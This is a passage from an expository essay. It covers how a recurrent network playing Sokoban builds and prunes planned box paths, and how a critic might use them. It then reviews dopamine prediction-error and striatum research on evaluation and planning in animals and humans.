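Some of the agent's mistakes fit this conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. In another level, it kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target. An agent that compared complete plans should reject that, since no plan that requires it can finish the level.

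But the probes were trained on the critic's output, a single estimate for the present state, so they would miss any plan scores the network held in another form. DRC also feeds averages of its channels back into its layers. A number much like the critic's estimate could therefore reach the plan without passing through the critic, although one number for the whole board would not rank two paths.

### How the network builds a path

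In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that researchers can read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the released network and classified 59 as path channels. For example, if a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

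The network builds a path roughly as follows.

1. Start. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Extend. Other kernels pass the activation on to the next square, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Prune. Obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.
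4. Select. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The paper calls this winner-takes-all.

A further set of channels then picks out the next move at the agent's own square.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the channels' stored values before each move. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

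The researchers tested pruning by making the negative activations positive. This kept the neighboring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions. They tested winner-takes-all on a level with two equally good paths. Normally one path soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels between the competing channels.

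The account also led to a fix for boards much larger than those in training, where activations faded before the path was complete. As a simplified example, suppose extending the path by one square multiplies the activation by 0.85. After 10 squares, 0.20 of it is left, and after 20 squares only 0.04. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong raises the factor to 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. When the researchers multiplied the real kernels by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before.

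Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same winner-takes-all pattern. But the explanation doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### An evaluator that ignores the step penalty

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the path activations resemble an internal value function. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along paths, and the strongest activation determines which path is chosen. However, the activations don't represent the penalty for each step, so length alone doesn't weaken a path's activation.

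The researchers demonstrated this in a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with each path complete except for the last two squares before the target. The network took the longer path, although the six extra pushes reduced its reward by 0.6. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network took the shorter path. It normally takes short paths because they connect first.

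These activations therefore measure something like how well a path connects a box to a target, rather than predicted return. But the critic has to account for the step penalty, and the paper suggests that it probably does so by counting active squares in the path channels.

If the counting explanation is right, the network first builds a plan, and the critic then estimates how much reward will follow from it. In AlphaGo, by contrast, the search used the value network's scores to choose a move. The counting explanation is still a hypothesis based mainly on the probes. Researchers could test it by adding squares to a stored path and checking whether the critic's output falls by the expected amount.

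The paper also concludes that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a network that has learned to search internally. This seems to conflict with the earlier low-confidence finding against search, but that paper's definition of search allows partial plans, and winner-takes-all selects among partial paths. Whether this counts as search depends mostly on whether a path's strength evaluates its outcome. The strength reflects whether the path hits a wall or reaches a target, so it evaluates at least part of the outcome.

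The design also suggests an answer to the joint requirement, the argument that reward can't train any part of search until the others exist. In DRC, the extension kernels act partly as a model, because they encode where a push would move a box, and they also spread the signals that evaluate a path. A kernel that extends a path by one square could already help with a box two squares from its target. Reward could then improve planning gradually, even before a separate evaluator exists. This is an inference from the finished network, since the researchers didn't test how useful each kernel was early in training.

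### Plans in other networks

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has no memory, and each of its layers runs only once per move. A probe could still read its planned box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as in DRC. The plan improved from one layer to the next rather than over repeated passes through the same layers. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC, and it couldn't use extra time. Repeating layers therefore isn't necessary for storing a plan, but it probably helps build a good one.

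Jenner and colleagues (2024) found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network as well, but Bush and colleagues note that this work didn't investigate a broader ability to plan. The Sokoban studies go further because they show how a plan forms and what happens when researchers change it.

### Did the value loss help create the plan?

A critic that uses the plan after training could also have helped to create it. Predicting the return in Sokoban requires estimating how many moves remain, and a network can do this better if it works out the path. The value loss would then favor features that represent paths, even before the actor could use them. However, the separate channels for up, down, left and right are more likely to come from the policy gradient, because the actor needs the path's direction and the critic needs only its length.

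The timing is consistent with either explanation. The winner-takes-all pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Measuring the critic's accuracy in copies of the network saved around that time would show whether good value predictions came before or after the pattern, but the order alone wouldn't prove that one caused the other.

The critic may contribute by shaping the shared layers, by reducing noise in the actor's updates, or both. Four kinds of training run could separate these two effects.

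| Run | Value loss trains the recurrent layers | Critic supplies the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Yes | Yes |
| Separate critic network | No | Yes |
| Value prediction only as an extra task | Yes | No |
| No critic | No | No |

The runs without a critic could use GRPO's group average as their baseline. Researchers would need to compare networks at equal solve rates as well as at equal training time, because noisier updates could delay every ability, not just planning. They could then look for path channels, test the effect of thinking steps and measure the winner-takes-all pattern. They would need to train several networks per design, since even standard training produces somewhat different channels each time.

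If path channels formed equally well with a separate critic, the value loss wouldn't be needed to create them. If they formed without any critic, planning in this network wouldn't depend on a learned predictor of return. If they formed with a separate critic but not without one, the critic would contribute mainly by giving the actor better training signals.

Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks without reinforcement learning by having them imitate an expert's moves. The three-layer version again generalized better than a smaller one, but the researchers measured only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves, not whether the networks contained plans. Looking for path channels in such a network would be an easier first test. Finding them would show that this architecture can learn to plan without a value loss, although the expert's moves might already reflect planning.

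## Evaluation and planning in animal brains

In the Sokoban networks, the critic's output depends on the plan but doesn't feed back into it. Many neuroscientists think that part of the animal brain also learns to predict reward much as a critic does, but some experiments suggest that animals use these predictions in planning, as Byrnes's account of the brain requires.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

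The theory concerns the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. Their main input region, the striatum, receives the chemical messenger dopamine from neurons in the midbrain. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many of these neurons in monkeys fire in a pattern very like the TD error. Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. These neurons didn't change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

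The TD error would behave the same way. If a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows, learning moves the error of +1 from the juice to the light, much as in Barto's example of the monkey. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is −1.

Experiments on rats have tested whether this dopamine signal causes learning. If a light already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a second cue, the food causes no prediction error and the rat learns little about the second cue. But when Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated the dopamine neurons, rats did learn about the second cue.

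A single error signal could train both a critic and an actor, as in the basic actor-critic loop. The usual proposal places the critic in the lower (ventral) striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) striatum.

### Learning with and without a choice

In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) tested this proposal in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

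In one task, participants chose between two patterns, one that brought fruit juice 60% of the time and one that brought it 30% of the time. In the control task, the computer chose, and participants only indicated which pattern it had picked. Participants could learn to predict juice in both tasks, but an actor could learn only in the first. Other trials used a tasteless liquid, to rule out effects of having liquid in the mouth.

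The researchers calculated a prediction error for each trial and looked for brain regions whose activity followed it. Parts of the ventral striatum did so in both tasks. The front of the caudate nucleus, in the dorsal striatum, did so only in the task where participants made choices, and a direct comparison confirmed that its response was stronger in that task.

The proposal predicts this, but participants showed little behavioral evidence of learning in the control task. They came to respond faster on juice trials than on neutral ones, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.054). Some of the caudate's extra response could therefore reflect greater engagement when people choose for themselves.

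The result also doesn't specifically support the actor-critic algorithm, because O'Doherty and colleagues calculated the errors with a different method, advantage learning. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, designed a task to separate errors about states, which an actor-critic uses, from errors about actions, which Q-learning uses. They report evidence for both kinds of error.

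### Objections to the mapping

*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that in rats, the dorsal striatum was important for performing a skill but not for learning it, while the ventral striatum was critical for learning. An actor should learn the policy as well as carry it out, so the paper calls the ventral striatum a "director" rather than a critic.

Other researchers divide the striatum differently. Small compartments called striosomes are scattered throughout it, within a larger region called the matrix. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, adopt a proposal from the 1990s that places the critic in the striosomes and the actor in the matrix. Only the striosomes have strong direct connections to the dopamine neurons, and a critic would need such connections for its predictions to affect the error signal.

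The ventral striatum also has a higher proportion of striosomes, which could make the whole region look like a critic in a brain scan. O'Doherty and colleagues noted that their scans were too coarse to distinguish striosomes from the matrix. However, Koszeghy and Passecker know of no direct evidence for the striosome proposal's claim that the matrix specifically acts as the actor.

### Dopamine signals that don't track reward

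Many dopamine neurons don't appear to signal reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa find this signal clearest in neurons that connect to the ventral striatum.

Some exceptions require only small changes to the theory. For example, dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the error should be zero. A TD model can reproduce this if the predicted value climbs more and more steeply near the goal.

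Learning that involves no reward is harder to explain. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats during sensory preconditioning. In such a task, an animal might first learn that a click follows a tone, and later that food follows the click. The experimenter then plays the tone alone. If the animal expects food, it must have combined the two lessons, because food never followed the tone.

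Dopamine followed errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected the inferred value. A critic that predicts only reward would learn nothing from the neutral cues, so dopamine may help train a model of the world as well as an evaluator.

A 2025 study, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, reports that dopamine in the tail of the mouse striatum signals errors in predicting the animal's own movements. This signal strengthens repeated responses to a sound whether or not they bring reward. It can't support reward-guided learning on its own, but it helps stabilize learning driven by reward prediction errors.

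In the dorsolateral striatum, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* finds an error based on only part of the reward prediction:

δ = r − Q_stim

Here r is the reward and Q_stim is the part of the chosen action's predicted value that comes from the stimulus. If a mouse expects a reward of 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from the stimulus, a reward of 1 gives an error of 0.5 instead of 0.2.

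Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new theory that will substantially improve or replace the temporal-difference (TD) account. There is strong evidence that some dopamine signals resemble reward prediction errors, but much less evidence that the brain has a single critic and a single actor.

### Reward cells at a choice point

An animal that plans has to evaluate outcomes before they happen, so the part of its brain that evaluates them should be active while it decides. In 2009, van der Meer and Redish looked for this activity in five rats running through a maze with four T-shaped junctions. At the last junction, only one direction led to food. The correct side stayed the same throughout a 40-minute session but could change between sessions.

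In earlier recordings from this maze, cells in the hippocampus that normally represent a rat's location briefly represented places ahead of it when the rat paused at the last junction. This could be the prediction step of planning. Van der Meer and Redish recorded from the ventral striatum to look for the evaluation step.

Researchers made 682 recordings of cells that responded to food. On the first ten laps of a session, these cells also fired more at the last junction, before the rat reached any food. By laps 61 to 70, the extra firing and the pauses had disappeared, although the cells responded to food as strongly as before.

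The researchers also estimated which part of the maze the combined activity of many cells represented. The estimated probability that this activity represented the feeder locations rose when rats paused at the junction for more than 2.5 seconds, and just before they turned back from a mistake.

The extra firing also appeared in cells that responded at only one of the two feeders on the rewarded side. The rats stopped at both feeders, so a response to standing still wouldn't explain the extra firing.

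The signal therefore appears when and where planning would need it, but the experiment doesn't show that it determines the choice. The researchers didn't block or alter the signal, and they didn't show that the cells scored left and right separately. They also identified these cells by their response to food, so the cells may represent expected food rather than the long-term value a critic learns. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* adds that little is known about how such expectations become linked to particular actions.

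### Habits and a model in the same signal

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, scanned 17 people during a task with two choices per trial. Participants first chose between two options, A and B. A led to a green pair of options 70% of the time and a pink pair 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Participants then chose one option from that pair and could win money, with odds that changed slowly over 201 trials.

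Suppose someone picks A, reaches the pink pair by the unlikely route and wins. Someone acting from habit would favor A next time because it came before a win, while someone using a model of the task would favor B because it usually leads to the pink pair. Participants' choices showed both influences. In the best-fitting model, the median weight was 61% on habit values and 39% on model-based values.

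Prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of value, whereas those of a critic that learned only from past rewards would not depend on the 70% and 30% odds. The signal also contained more model-based information in people whose choices relied more on the model. A separate test of activity at the start of each trial gave a less clear result, because the model's characteristic pattern appeared only in people whose choices were more model-based, not in the group as a whole.

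These results suggest that knowledge of the task affects the error signal. They don't show that a planner uses the critic's values, because that knowledge could be improving the critic's predictions instead.

People in Daw and colleagues' task may not have planned at the moment of choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an alternative, the successor representation, in which TD learning estimates how often each state will follow, separately from how much each state is worth. In the task, A leads to the pink state with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, so if pink becomes worth 0.5 more, A's value rises by 0.15 and B's by 0.35. The brain could calculate these increases by multiplying stored numbers, without simulating any outcomes.

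In *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012) used a similar two-stage task and found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices more model-based. Dopamine therefore seems to do more than train habits, although the result doesn't establish that dopamine carries the values a planner uses.

### Planning a few steps, then using stored values

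Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) provided the most direct behavioral evidence for reuse in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. They proposed that people look a limited number of steps ahead and then rely on stored values learned from past rewards, much as TD-MPC2 relies on its critic.

The experiment added a third stage to Daw and colleagues' task. Two choices led to one of four final states, only one of which held a reward at any time. The reward usually stayed in place for several trials. Each choice led to a common result with probability 0.7 and to a rare one otherwise. The table shows which first choice each strategy favors after a rewarded trial.

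| Results of the two choices | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning fitted the first choices best, with no contribution from stored values alone. The group with less time gave more weight to one-step planning. Some simpler comparisons were less clear. After unrewarded trials, for example, the two groups showed about the same amount of one-step planning.

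The pattern is hard to explain without some combination of a model and stored values, because the first two stages never gave a reward. A planner that looked one step ahead and had no stored values would have had no basis for preferring either option. But Keramati and colleagues didn't record brain activity, so the stored values could come from somewhere other than the ventral striatum. The stored values in their model are also action values learned by Q-learning, not the state values that an actor-critic's critic learns.

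As with a trained actor, the direct test would be to change the stored value of one predicted outcome and see whether the animal's choice changes.

### Whether value learning came before planning

The evidence here doesn't establish that animals could learn values long before any of them could plan. If they could, that would be an evolutionary precedent for an evaluator that forms before search.

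Dopamine signals resembling reward prediction errors occur in several species, including rats and monkeys. Rodents and primates also have corresponding regions of the striatum and prefrontal cortex. Their common ancestor probably had similar circuits. But rats and humans both show signs of planning, so comparing them can't establish whether evaluation or planning evolved first.

Dopamine also supports reward learning in insects, so some kind of value learning plausibly evolved early. However, an animal can learn from reward without a critic that predicts long-term return. Researchers can also easily miss planning in a species that does badly on laboratory tests, and planning may have evolved more than once or disappeared from some lineages. A stronger case that value learning came before planning would need comparable tests across many branches of the animal family tree, showing that value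 learning regularly occurs without planning in the branches that separated earliest.

Within an animal's lifetime, planning can come first and habits take over later. The rats' pauses and extra reward signals faded with practice, and *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* explains why planning should become gradually shallower as stored values become more accurate. But the rats already knew the general task from weeks of training, so their behavior doesn't show how either ability first arose.

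Even if the order in which evaluation and planning evolved were known, it would be only a loose guide to neural networks. Evolution selects whole organisms through inherited variation and doesn't follow a gradient through each part of a brain. A structure can persist because it serves one purpose and later acquire another. Genes also wire much of the brain before an animal has learned anything, so evolution may have supplied part of the planning procedure, as engineers did for AlphaGo. Animal brains are therefore better evidence that a planner can use learned values than that training on reward would produce one.
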